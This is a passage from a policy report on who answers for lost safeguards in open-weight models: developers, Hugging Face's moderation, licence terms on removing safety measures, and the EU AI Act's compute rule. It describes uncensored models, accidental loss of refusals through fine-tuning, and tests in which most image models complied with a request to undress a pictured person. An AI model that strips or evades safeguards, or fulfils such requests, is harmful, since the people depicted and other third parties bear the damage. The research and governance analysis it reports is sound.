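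Publishing a test also doesn't settle what counts as an acceptable result. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both put a lot of weight on whether their models were more dangerous than those already available. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent one. But every release raises the baseline for the next, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of seemingly small steps could eventually produce a very dangerous model.

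### How much to ask of developers

It is far easier to set rules for original developers than for the people who uncensor their models. Most of the uncensored models in the 10a Labs census derive from the models of a few large companies, while more than a thousand accounts make the uncensored versions. The companies also have the money and expertise for tests that no hobbyist could run, and they can act before anyone downloads a model. If responsibility follows control, as Buytaert proposes, they should answer for what they do before release.

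That principle also limits what original developers should answer for. A developer can't recall a fine-tune or correct its weights, and often can't find it. Marks hidden in a model's weights could help to trace its descendants, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression and merging can make current marks undetectable. Tracing the descent of models on Hugging Face by comparing their weights would take millions of comparisons. Developers could therefore meet a duty to keep every derivative safe only by not publishing weights at all.

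Some people would welcome that outcome, but it would have drawbacks. When commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in, the company needed an open-weight model it could run itself. There is also little agreement on where to draw the line. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of access between closed and open, argues that governance of how, when and whether to release powerful open-weight models lags behind the models themselves.

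A narrower duty seems more reasonable. Developers could test how well their safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning, such as on code or medical text, and publish the results with the weights. Qi and colleagues ran a basic version of this test in 2023. Developers could also supply a short safety test for people who modify the models and a patch like NICT's for each model family.

OpenAI notes in its gpt-oss documentation that other parties will make their own decisions about how to keep their systems safe, but the modifier in Chain A didn't know there was a decision to make. A clear warning from the developer that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, along with a test that takes an afternoon to run, might have prevented the harm. The modifier could still have ignored both, but then could not have blamed the developer for failing to warn them.

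Casper and colleagues describe private companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models as limited. A developer that publishes unflattering results may also lose users to one that publishes nothing. Voluntary frameworks alone are unlikely to change these incentives.

None of this would help in Chain B. There, the developer could have reduced the danger only before release, by leaving some knowledge out of the model or keeping the weights private. After release, it could do little more than report the hobbyist's page to the hub.

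## What Hugging Face's rules require and how they are enforced

If the original developer in Chain B reports the hobbyist's page, Hugging Face has to decide whether to keep hosting it. The company has reserved the power to remove almost anything, but its rules are mostly about harmful content. An uncensored model is a tool that may or may not produce such content, depending on who uses it. Most publicly known enforcement concerns sexual deepfakes. The rules on those are much clearer, but Hugging Face has often been slow to enforce them.

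### What uploaders agree to

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post and prohibit unlawful or misleading content. The company may remove content whenever it has a concern, and may close an account with or without cause. People download models at their own risk, and the company limits its liability for free services to $50. Uploaders also agree to cover the company's costs if their content leads to a claim against it, unless the claim arises directly from the company's own fraud, gross negligence or similar misconduct.

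A separate content policy lists what people may not post. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, captured a version in August 2026 that bans all sexual material involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes further bans on terrorist content, harassment, sexual content created without explicit consent, and publishing private information. The policy also bans content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, and promises immediate action against clear violations.

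The ban on malicious code shows how hard it is to apply rules about content to models. Any good coding model can write malware, so the ban, if read literally, would cover a large part of the site. Hugging Face presumably means models made or advertised for writing malware. The purpose of a general uncensored model is harder to determine, because the same file might help a criminal, a novelist or a security researcher.

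Even if no one has complained, uploaders must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The policy applies this duty particularly to machine-learning files, so the duty covers what a model could produce as well as what its page displays.

None of these provisions requires anyone who modifies a base model to keep or restore its safeguards, or to disclose that they have become weaker. The duty to minimise risk comes closest, but if it is taken literally, it is difficult to see how the maker of an uncensored text model could comply. The two such models that Tech Against Terrorism tested helped with nearly all terrorism-related requests. Thousands of openly labelled uncensored models remain on the site, so Hugging Face must either interpret the duty narrowly or rarely enforce it against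 them.

Even under a strict interpretation, this duty would cover only two kinds of harm. A fine-tune that gives dangerous medical advice or helps with fraud would not breach it, however much of its safety training it had lost. It is also unclear what steps are "appropriate" for someone who does not know that training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

The ban on misleading content could apply to some accidental losses of safeguards. In the NICT audit, one fine-tune's page advertised training on a content-safety dataset, but the model was much less safe than its base model. Hugging Face could reasonably ask the maker to correct that page. The same argument doesn't apply to the coding model in Chain A, because its page doesn't mention safety.

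Hugging Face could restrict uncensored models more strictly without rewriting its policy, so continuing to host them is a choice. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company reserves the right to restrict other kinds of content if developments in AI create new risks.

### How reports work

Someone who objects to a model can report its repository as an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working or "other". Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. A report about a comment goes to the company's moderation team instead. People can also email the company about safety problems.

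Hugging Face described consent as a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) and said it would help users and repository owners resolve conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". If a moderator intervenes, the sanctions include disabling access to the content and suspending or terminating the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

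A public discussion works well when safeguards were lost by accident. If a user finds that the coding model in Chain A now answers dangerous questions, a public report would warn other visitors and give the modifier a chance to fix it. It is a poor way to handle deepfakes, because the person depicted would have to draw attention to the tool to complain about it. It also does little about an uncensored model, because the owner already knows the safeguards are missing and probably regards that as the model's main attraction.

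### The models that Civitai banned

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* tested the company's commitment to consent by reporting that it hosted more than 5,000 models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. The models came from Civitai, a hub used heavily for pornographic image generation. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai had announced in May that it would ban such models, and it deleted at least 50,000. Hundreds of users organised to archive them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

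The re-uploaders gave the files generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Visitors found them through an outside website that matched deleted models with their new copies. A moderator who saw one of these pages might not have known whom the model depicted. 404 Media also noted that Hugging Face's policy didn't explicitly ban models of real people, which can have legitimate uses such as satire. But most of these models depicted female celebrities, and the outlet had previously shown that people used such models to make sexual images without consent.

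Hugging Face could still have found many of the copies. Researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models with a digital fingerprint for each file, and 404 Media used it to trace copies through the archive's website. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so Hugging Face could have compared the list with its own files without judging any images. This would have missed altered copies, but the archivists were trying to preserve the originals.

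Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still available more than a week later. One was explicitly designed to make sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and had been on the site for almost five months. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the prolific uploaders.

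The problem persisted for at least another year. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user with more than a dozen tools explicitly intended to make fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

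These articles show that Hugging Face left up material that clearly broke its rules after journalists had pointed it out. They can't show how much it removes without prompting, because the reporters were looking for failures. The pages that Transformer found often had explicit file names, so missing them is harder to excuse than missing a file called "Test model".

Civitai's ban also had some effect. The 5,000 models that 404 Media traced are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted, although others may have reappeared elsewhere. Many of the models that are still available became harder to find. Civitai imposed the ban because payment processors threatened its income, and that kind of pressure may be more effective than a policy that a hub enforces at its own discretion.

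That discretion can also produce inconsistent results. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models for imitating the Chinese president's singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that impersonation without consent broke the site's rules, a reason that would presumably apply to the Biden models too.

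There is less evidence about enforcement against uncensored text models. The prolific repackager's account vanished, but 10a Labs do not establish whether Hugging Face removed it or the owner did.

### AI Forensics' tests

On 28 July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published a broader investigation of Spaces, small applications that let people run a model in a browser without installing anything. Many Spaces run on Hugging Face's own computers, which matters for responsibility because the company has much more control over them than over a downloaded model.

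Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had an AI model examine the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded image. This review could have missed safeguards built into the underlying models, so the researchers also tested nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a six-word request to make the person topless. Seven complied without the researchers trying to get around any safeguards.

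For the third test, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions, 73% of which they classified as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7% (roughly 50) concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound, since they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the share could also be too high, because every request failed and some people may have tried several wordings. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses that would have let them count individuals. An AI model did most of the classification, with manual checks on a sample. None of this changes the main finding that many people went to ordinary-looking tools on Hugging Face for this purpose and that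 the most prominent tools would usually have fulfilled such requests.

Some of the seven models may never have had safeguards, and Bouchaud and Semenzin did not compare them with earlier versions to see whether any had been lost. Their results are more direct evidence of whether a hub will enforce a clear rule when the prohibited use happens on its own service.

WIRED initially reported that Hugging Face had not answered its questions about moderation. Some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company, though this may have been a coincidence. Two days later, Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and was working on it. The company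 had also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried and how many tools it had removed.

Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a system. A week after the report, AI Forensics used the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The researchers had run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce such images.

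Both sides may be partly right. Spaces run many kinds of code, so a single filter for every request could be hard to build. But Hugging Face could find the worst tools without one. It could test popular image-editing Spaces before promoting them and, if any fail, require their owners to add a filter. The prototype is good evidence that this is feasible, though the project page gives no figures for false alarms or missed tools.

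### Rules on other hubs

GitHub decides whether a synthetic-media tool breaks its rules by looking at the whole project, including how the owner has configured and marketed it, what its documentation contains, which outside sites it links to and what support the owner provides. This is a sensible way to distinguish a general image editor from a tool for undressing people in photos. Applied to language models, it would treat a page offering an uncensored model for security research differently from one offering the same weights for fraud.

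It also has a weakness, because a maker can change the description without changing the model. In the Civitai case, the context was on an outside site that linked to Hugging Face, so a moderator who followed links from the model's page would not have found it. GitHub allows itself to consider any other relevant facts, but someone has to find them first.

Civitai's ban on models of real people is simpler to enforce because it doesn't depend on the maker's intentions, but it also excludes satire. A similar rule for text models, banning any fine-tune that answers harmful requests, would be hard to apply because even safety-trained base models answer some of them.

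Ollama and ModelScope both host uncensored models, regardless of their terms. A strict policy at Hugging Face would therefore move some, but not all, of the supply to sites where people already look for models.

### What a hub could do about lost safeguards

A hub has options other than removing a model, and removal would be excessive for most accidental losses of safeguards. The other options would have different effects in the two chains.

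| Measure | Chain A: accidental loss | Chain B: deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Label the page | Could tell the firm that nobody has reported a safety test | Adds little, because the page already advertises the removal |
| Demote it in search | Would hide a useful coding model | Fewer people would find the model by chance |
| Restrict access | The firm would probably qualify and download it anyway | Could keep out some users and record who the others are |
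| Scan uploads | Helps only if the hub runs the model | Could find exact copies and openly labelled models |
| Require a safety test | Would probably reveal a large loss | Would confirm what the maker has already said |
| Offer a patched version | Could repair the model, if testing shows that the patch works | Few people would choose it |

Labels take the least effort. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which people can add to keep violent or sexual content from visitors who haven't asked for it. Visitors then have to click through a warning. ConductAtlas points out that the warning discloses what the page contains but does not verify who is entering. The tag also depends on uploaders knowing that their model needs it, so it would not have helped in Chain A.

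A better label for accidental loss of safeguards would be "no safety test after fine-tuning", which Hugging Face could show on every derivative until its maker reported a test. Hugging Face would not need to know anything about the model to apply it. The label would have given the firm in Chain A a reason to ask about safety. But few model descriptions mention safety, so the label would appear on almost every page, and visitors might soon ignore it.

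Demotion works best when people rely on the hub to find tools. AI Forensics found tools through Hugging Face's own ranking and through a search for adult content, so moving them down the list could have an effect. It would not have affected the re-uploaded Civitai models, which visitors reached from outside the hub. Action by a few hubs may still matter, because *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that sexually explicit AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few distribution platforms.

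A hub could preserve some legitimate uses of uncensored models by restricting downloads to users whose identities it has checked, such as police trainers and security researchers. It would have to pay for the checks and decide whose reasons were good enough, the kind of power the developer of the removal tool objected to. An approved user could also publish the file elsewhere.

Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and people can see the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A similar notice about safeguards would fit easily on the same page, but the result would be harder to produce. A scanner can find malicious code by inspecting a file, whereas somebody has to run a model and judge its answers to find out what it refuses.

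That makes a compulsory safety test the most useful measure in Chain A and the most expensive. Hugging Face couldn't run an audit like NICT's on millions of models, but it could start with those downloaded more than a certain number of times. On Lin and colleagues' list, a threshold of 10,000 would cover only about 900 models, which account for most of the downloads.

Hugging Face would also have to choose a pass mark, and a test that rewarded refusals alone would encourage modifiers to make their models refuse everything. Publishing each model's scores next to those of its base model would be more sensible than deleting every model that falls below the pass mark. A small firm could then compare coding models on safety as easily as on coding ability.

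The hub is also a natural place to distribute patches. It could store one for each model family and offer it on the pages of derivative models, which would solve part of the delivery problem in Chain A. But because the NICT patch made some models worse overall, the hub would have to test each patched model before offering it under its own name.

### Legal duties in Europe and Australia

Outside the United States, a hub also has duties that it can't change in its terms. (Whether Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers a hub that hosts models is a separate question.)

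The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. A sufficiently clear report can give the service knowledge of the content, and the service must then act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. If the service removes the content, it must tell the uploader why. The law bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload, so Hugging Face can often wait for a report.

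This "notice and action" system applies only to illegal content, such as an image showing child sexual abuse. A coding model that has lost some of its refusals generally isn't illegal, so a report about it would not oblige the hub to do anything. The same is probably true of many general-purpose uncensored models. The EU has now banned nudification tools, however, as Euronews' *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) reported on 2 December.

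French authorities acted before the ban. After AI Forensics published its findings, France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). She also alerted Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content, and the media regulator Arcom. A referral is a request to investigate, not a finding that the company broke the law. AI Forensics drew no legal conclusions.

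The Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face seems to be well below that threshold. It has 18 million users worldwide, according to Nvidia's announcement, though the legal count also includes visitors without accounts. A hub that is central to the supply of AI models can therefore be too small to fall under the duties that would best suit its role.

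Australia's online safety standard for "designated internet services", a broad category that covers many websites and apps, is more specific and treats model distribution platforms as a separate type of service. This is probably why Hugging Face requires uploaders to minimise the risk of child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Both terms come from the Australian rules, and ConductAtlas indexes the clause as one for Australian users, although it summarises the clause as applying to everyone.

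If the clause binds only Australians, few of the people who make or repackage uncensored models have to follow it. If it binds everyone, Hugging Face has a worldwide rule, based on Australian law, about what models can do, and a stronger basis for removing uncensored models than it seems to have used. Under either reading, modifiers don't have to restore a base model's other safeguards.

### The rules in the two chains

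In Chain A, the modifier probably hasn't broken any of Hugging Face's rules. The coding model has a legitimate purpose, and its page contains no false claim about safety. Under Hugging Face's terms, the firm accepted the risk when it downloaded the model, so it has little hope of recovering its losses from the company. Hugging Face could encourage a repair by showing a warning or hosting a corrected file, but it has no duty to look for the fault.

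The harmed customer may not be bound by those terms. A contract between Hugging Face and its users can't normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, though the clause limiting liability to third parties may suggest otherwise. The customer would still need a legal basis for suing Hugging Face, and the firm that ran the chatbot would be a more obvious defendant.

In Chain B, Hugging Face could remove the hobbyist's model today. The strongest ground would be the duty to minimise the risk of exploitation and terrorist material, and if that didn't apply, the company could rely on its general discretion. The repackager would have no better defence than the hobbyist, because under the terms each uploader is responsible for what they post, even if someone else removed the safeguards.

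Because a few repackagers do so much of the conversion, Hugging Face could affect more of the supply by contacting them. It could ask them to stop converting uncensored models, or to convert only those whose makers have documented a legitimate purpose.

Removing the model would not stop the app maker from using it, since they already have a copy and don't need an account to run it. Removal also would not compensate the injured third party. The hobbyist has promised to cover Hugging Face's costs if the model leads to a claim, but that promise does not cover the victim. Hugging Face may be most useful to the victim as a source for the hobbyist's name, since its terms require accurate account details and a court might order the company to disclose them.

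## What model licences require of people who modify a model

The original developer can report the hobbyist's page in Chain B, and may also be able to invoke its licence on the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids people to remove safeguards on purpose, and Google's terms for older Gemma models contain a vaguer ban. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which cover most Qwen models, DeepSeek's main models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, allow removal. Google and Meta also released new models under Apache 2.0 in 2026. None of these licences requires anyone to restore safeguards that a model has lost.

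### The terms compared

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, modify and redistribute the model for free if they follow a separate acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which is almost exactly what the hobbyist in Chain B does. Meta's earlier *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, the family that includes the small Llama models in the NICT audit, contained the same clause.

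However, the clause appears in a list of ways to violate the law or other people's rights, and removing refusals from a model on one's own computer usually does neither. The hobbyist could therefore argue that the clause only covers removal for an unlawful purpose. Meta could reply that the clause would then add nothing, because the same list already bans illegal activity. Meta's interpretation seems better, but courts sometimes read an unclear term against the company that drafted it.

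The word "intentionally" excludes Chain A, because whoever modified the coding model didn't set out to remove anything. Another clause, which requires licensees to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their AI system, might apply later. If the firm in Chain A learned that its chatbot had lost safeguards, it would have to warn its customers but would not have to repair the model. The clause also gives licensees a reason not to test, because they only have to disclose dangers they know about.

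Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the models before Gemma 4 and work similarly. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bars "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". It doesn't define safety filters, and the phrase could mean only external filters, not refusals trained into the weights. The policy also bans sexually explicit content unless it has a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose. This ban affects many of the role-play models that Lin and colleagues counted, whether or not their makers removed any safeguards.

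The first version of the Gemma terms came closer to requiring users to install repairs, since they had to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". The software developer Willison (2024) objected that an update can break prompts people have carefully tested. Google has since dropped the requirement, which would not have repaired existing fine-tunes anyway.

Apache 2.0 and MIT allow any use or modification. People who redistribute the model must keep the licence text and copyright notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed. The mark does not show whether the changes made the model less safe. OpenAI only asks users "to comply with all applicable law" in the short *Usage Policy* it added to gpt-oss. Someone who removes gpt-oss's safeguards therefore breaks no licence term unless a law forbids the removal.

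| | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | Apache 2.0 and MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | Banned if intentional | Ban on circumventing "safety filters", which may not cover trained refusals | Allowed |
| Harmful uses | Long list of banned uses | Long list, including most sexual content | No limits in the licence |
| Later recipients | Must get a copy of the agreement; using the model counts as accepting it | Must get a copy; any further licence must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term | Must get the licence text and notices |
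| Developer's remedy | End the licence and demand deletion; pass on the cost of other people's claims | End the licence and demand deletion, including of derivatives; restrict use "remotely or otherwise" | Act against people who drop the notices |

Google's power to restrict use remotely could matter for a hosted service, but Google can't switch off a file on someone's laptop.

The restrictive licences are becoming less common among new models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published on 2 April, announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and promised developers they would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a model for local use, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Willison (2026) called its licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

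Gemma models released before Gemma 4 are still covered by their original terms, which restrict use. The 10a Labs census ended in March 2026, before Gemma 4 came out, so all the Gemma derivatives it counted came from models with those restrictions.

### From base model to app

If the hobbyist in Chain B started from Llama 4, they accepted Meta's agreement by using the model. The agreement requires anyone who publishes a modified version to include a copy of the agreement and a notice file, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". Meta grants people who live in the European Union no rights in the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text.

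The repackager has to pass on the same documents. It removed no safeguards itself, but the clause on safety measures also bans enabling "functionality disabled by Meta", and Meta could argue that a compressed copy without refusals does this. The app maker must also pass on the agreement and tell users about known dangers, and here the danger is obvious from the model's description.

On paper, the licence applies to everyone who receives the model, including the app maker, but in practice this depends on each person passing it on. If the repackager leaves out the agreement, the app maker may never see it, and a court may be reluctant to enforce terms that the app maker had no real chance to read.

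Most fine-tunes keep the licence label of their base model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face and found a different licence in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Derivatives of Gemma that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions. Google let modifiers add their own terms only if these did not conflict with the original ones.

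The 15% figure is for all licences combined. The rate may well be higher for restrictive licences, since people who modify an Apache-licensed model have little reason to change its licence.

Licence terms are lost far more often at the step from model to application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains in which a dataset was used to train a model on Hugging Face and an application on GitHub then used the model. It grouped licences by the kind of obligation they impose, and one group was licences written for machine learning, such as Llama's, which usually restrict how people may use a model. Where every link in the chain had a recognisable licence, applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept that licence in only 4.2% of cases and had a permissive one instead in 78%.

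The paper's main example is StarCoder, a model for writing code whose licence prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. Of all the chains linking a model with a known licence to an application, a quarter ended in an application that declared no licence.

These figures don't mean that 96% of the developers broke a licence, because Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, not legal status, and an application can lawfully have its own licence for its own code. Many of the applications may also contain no weights and instead load the model by name from Hugging Face, so that each user downloads it from a page that still displays the original licence. But someone who reads only the application's licence wouldn't learn that the model it uses comes with restrictions.

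In an earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications violated the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence. The result depends heavily on how one reads those licences. Under the compatibility rules of the EU's licensing tool, which were designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 3.2%. The researchers consider their own rules more accurate because they take account of use restrictions. That seems fair, but no court has reviewed their judgments on individual links.

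In that study, only 0.4% of the applications kept a machine-learning licence. The later figure of 4.2% isn't evidence of an improvement, because it comes from a different sample.

Much of the loss is probably due to carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that 86% of the conflicts between models and applications would disappear if the developer picked a different licence for the application. People neglect undemanding licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the models it examined with an Apache 2.0, MIT or similar label lacked the licence text that these licences require. Even when a model came with the right notices, fewer than 6% of the applications that used it preserved them. If so few people copy a text file, they are unlikely to preserve a model's safeguards just because a licence requires it.

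### How many downloads come with use restrictions

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, published in December 2025 by Longpre, Akiki and others, gives the best estimate of the share of model downloads these restrictions cover. The researchers had people label 2,875 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with an acceptable use policy received 14.5% of the sample's downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, models under licences that allow any use received 55.1%, and models with no documented licence received 31.2%.

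The researchers write in their discussion that licences with use conditions increased. That may be true over a longer period, but their figures since 2023 show a fall and then no change. Their data end in August 2025, before Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, so the share of new models with such licences has probably fallen further.

Use restrictions are more common by number of models than by downloads. In April 2025, 19% of the licence labels that Jewitt and colleagues found on models were for machine-learning licences and 63% were for permissive ones. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them may partly reflect the many little-used derivatives of Llama and Gemma.

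The large share of models with no documented licence is a problem for both sides of the licensing debate. Under copyright law, nobody may by default copy or modify a work without a licence, so these models are in theory more restricted than Llama, though hardly anyone treats them that way.

### Enforcement and copyright

Someone could report the hobbyist's model to the email address Meta publishes for policy violations. Meta could then end the licence, demand deletion and ask Hugging Face to remove the page. How often developers do this isn't public, but the many uncensored Llama and Gemma models still on the hub suggest that they don't do it systematically. Laufer and colleagues infer from the drift towards permissive licences that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

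Developers have little to gain from suing a hobbyist who breaches a model licence. The hobbyist probably has no money, may be anonymous and may live far from California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under Meta's and Google's terms. A lawsuit could also annoy the community that makes open models popular, and the modified model would remain available elsewhere.

Hubs are in a better position to act on licences, and Hugging Face has promoted licensing as a way of governing models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) discuss the removal of the models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing as a case of licence enforcement, and describe licence-based moderation as creative but potentially unsustainable. A hub that enforces licences has to apply each developer's rules, so it might have to treat two equally dangerous models differently because one is based on Llama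 and the other on Qwen.

A licence's power also depends on whether copyright protects model weights, which is contested. Copyright protects what people create. Code and documentation clearly qualify, but an automated process sets the weights. Developers can argue that they shape the weights by choosing the data and methods. The counterargument is that nobody chooses the individual numbers. Meta avoids the question by licensing its "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, without specifying which rights exist in the weights.

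If copyright applies, everyone who copies the weights needs permission, including a repackager who never read the agreement. Meta could then send the hub a copyright notice and sue for infringement. Jewitt and colleagues cite a precedent from ordinary software, in which the Court of Milan decided that a distributor that ignored the conditions of an open-source licence had lost the licence retroactively, so its commercial distribution was an infringement.

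If copyright doesn't apply, Meta has to rely mainly on contract. It would need to show that the repackager and the app maker had each accepted the terms, and it would struggle to prove a financial loss from the misuse of a model it gives away.

A ban on removing safeguards may also be easier to enforce through copyright than a ban on particular uses. The hobbyist makes and publishes a modified copy, which is the kind of act copyright law controls. Someone who asks the finished model for a fraudulent email causes harm that has little to do with copying Meta's work.

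The licence lets Meta demand that the hobbyist delete the model, but not that they repair it, so even a complete victory for Meta would not restore the safeguards.

### Why the injured third party gains nothing

A licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who uses the model, so the injured third party in Chain B generally can't sue for a breach. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract that was meant to benefit them, but nothing in Meta's or Google's terms gives the public that right.

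Under Meta's agreement, licensees must cover the company against any third-party claim arising from their use or distribution of the model. If the victim sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its costs from the hobbyist. This requirement is not on the agreement's list of clauses that survive termination, so Meta might weaken its claim by terminating the hobbyist's licence first. Google's Gemma terms contain no such requirement.

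Both companies disclaim liability for what their models do, but these disclaimers, like Hugging Face's terms, should bind only people who agreed to them. If the victim sued the hobbyist under the general law, the licence might help the victim as evidence, because a hobbyist who had accepted a ban on removing safeguards would find it hard to claim they had no warning of the danger.

### Whether stricter terms would help

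The argument for stricter licences is that they are quick and cheap to introduce, because a developer can write one without waiting for a legislature. A licence can also apply in every country where people use the model. It may not deter a determined hobbyist, but it can influence companies with lawyers and reputations, and it gives a hub a clear reason to remove the page of a model that breaches it. Developers could also add terms on the accidental loss of safeguards, which present licences don't cover. These terms could require modifiers to run a short safety test and publish the result, or at least to state that they haven't run one.

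Supporters of open-source licensing reply that use restrictions fail to stop bad actors and burden everyone else. The evidence on lost licences supports the first claim. Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement", since no software checks whether people avoid the prohibited uses.

The burden on honest users is also real. Meta's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for research, so it could cover an outside team that strips a Llama model to find out how dangerous it would become, which is the test that Hadley wants developers to run themselves. Police trainers and security researchers would have the same difficulty. A cautious company might choose a model with simpler terms just to avoid the legal work, and Google evidently thought that many developers felt this way. (Use restrictions can also affect whether a model counts as open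 source under the EU AI Act.)

The open-source reply is convincing for Chain B, because a hobbyist who dislikes Meta's terms can start from Qwen, as many already do, so a stricter Llama licence would mostly change which model people modify.

The argument is less convincing for Chain A, where the modifier isn't trying to evade anything and might well follow a simple instruction. Requiring modifiers to state whether they tested the model's safety would burden them much less than a list of banned uses. Most would probably overlook this requirement in a licence, as they overlook the notices, so a hub's label for untested derivatives would probably work better.

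## The EU AI Act and the one-third compute rule

Unlike a licence, which binds only those who accept it, the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI model on the European market, wherever they live. But nearly all the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's "provider", and the European Commission expects few people who modify a model to become providers. The Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

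### Providers of models and providers of systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, different companies can provide the model and the system, and each may have duties. The firm in Chain A, which built a chatbot on someone else's coding model, is the provider of a system. The Act uses "deployer" only for people and organisations that use a system for non-private purposes.

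The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify a model's provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. When a developer uploads a model to a hub such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for the millions of models it hosts.

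The definition also requires a commercial activity. A free release can be part of such an activity, but it is less clear whether a release by a hobbyist with no business interest is. The Commission's examples treat uploading a model to a hub as placing it on the market but don't discuss hobbyists, so some modifiers could argue that the rules don't apply to them at all.

### The arithmetic of the one-third rule

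The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks posed by the most advanced models. It uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an indicator of such a change. If the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the modifier should normally count as the provider of the new version.

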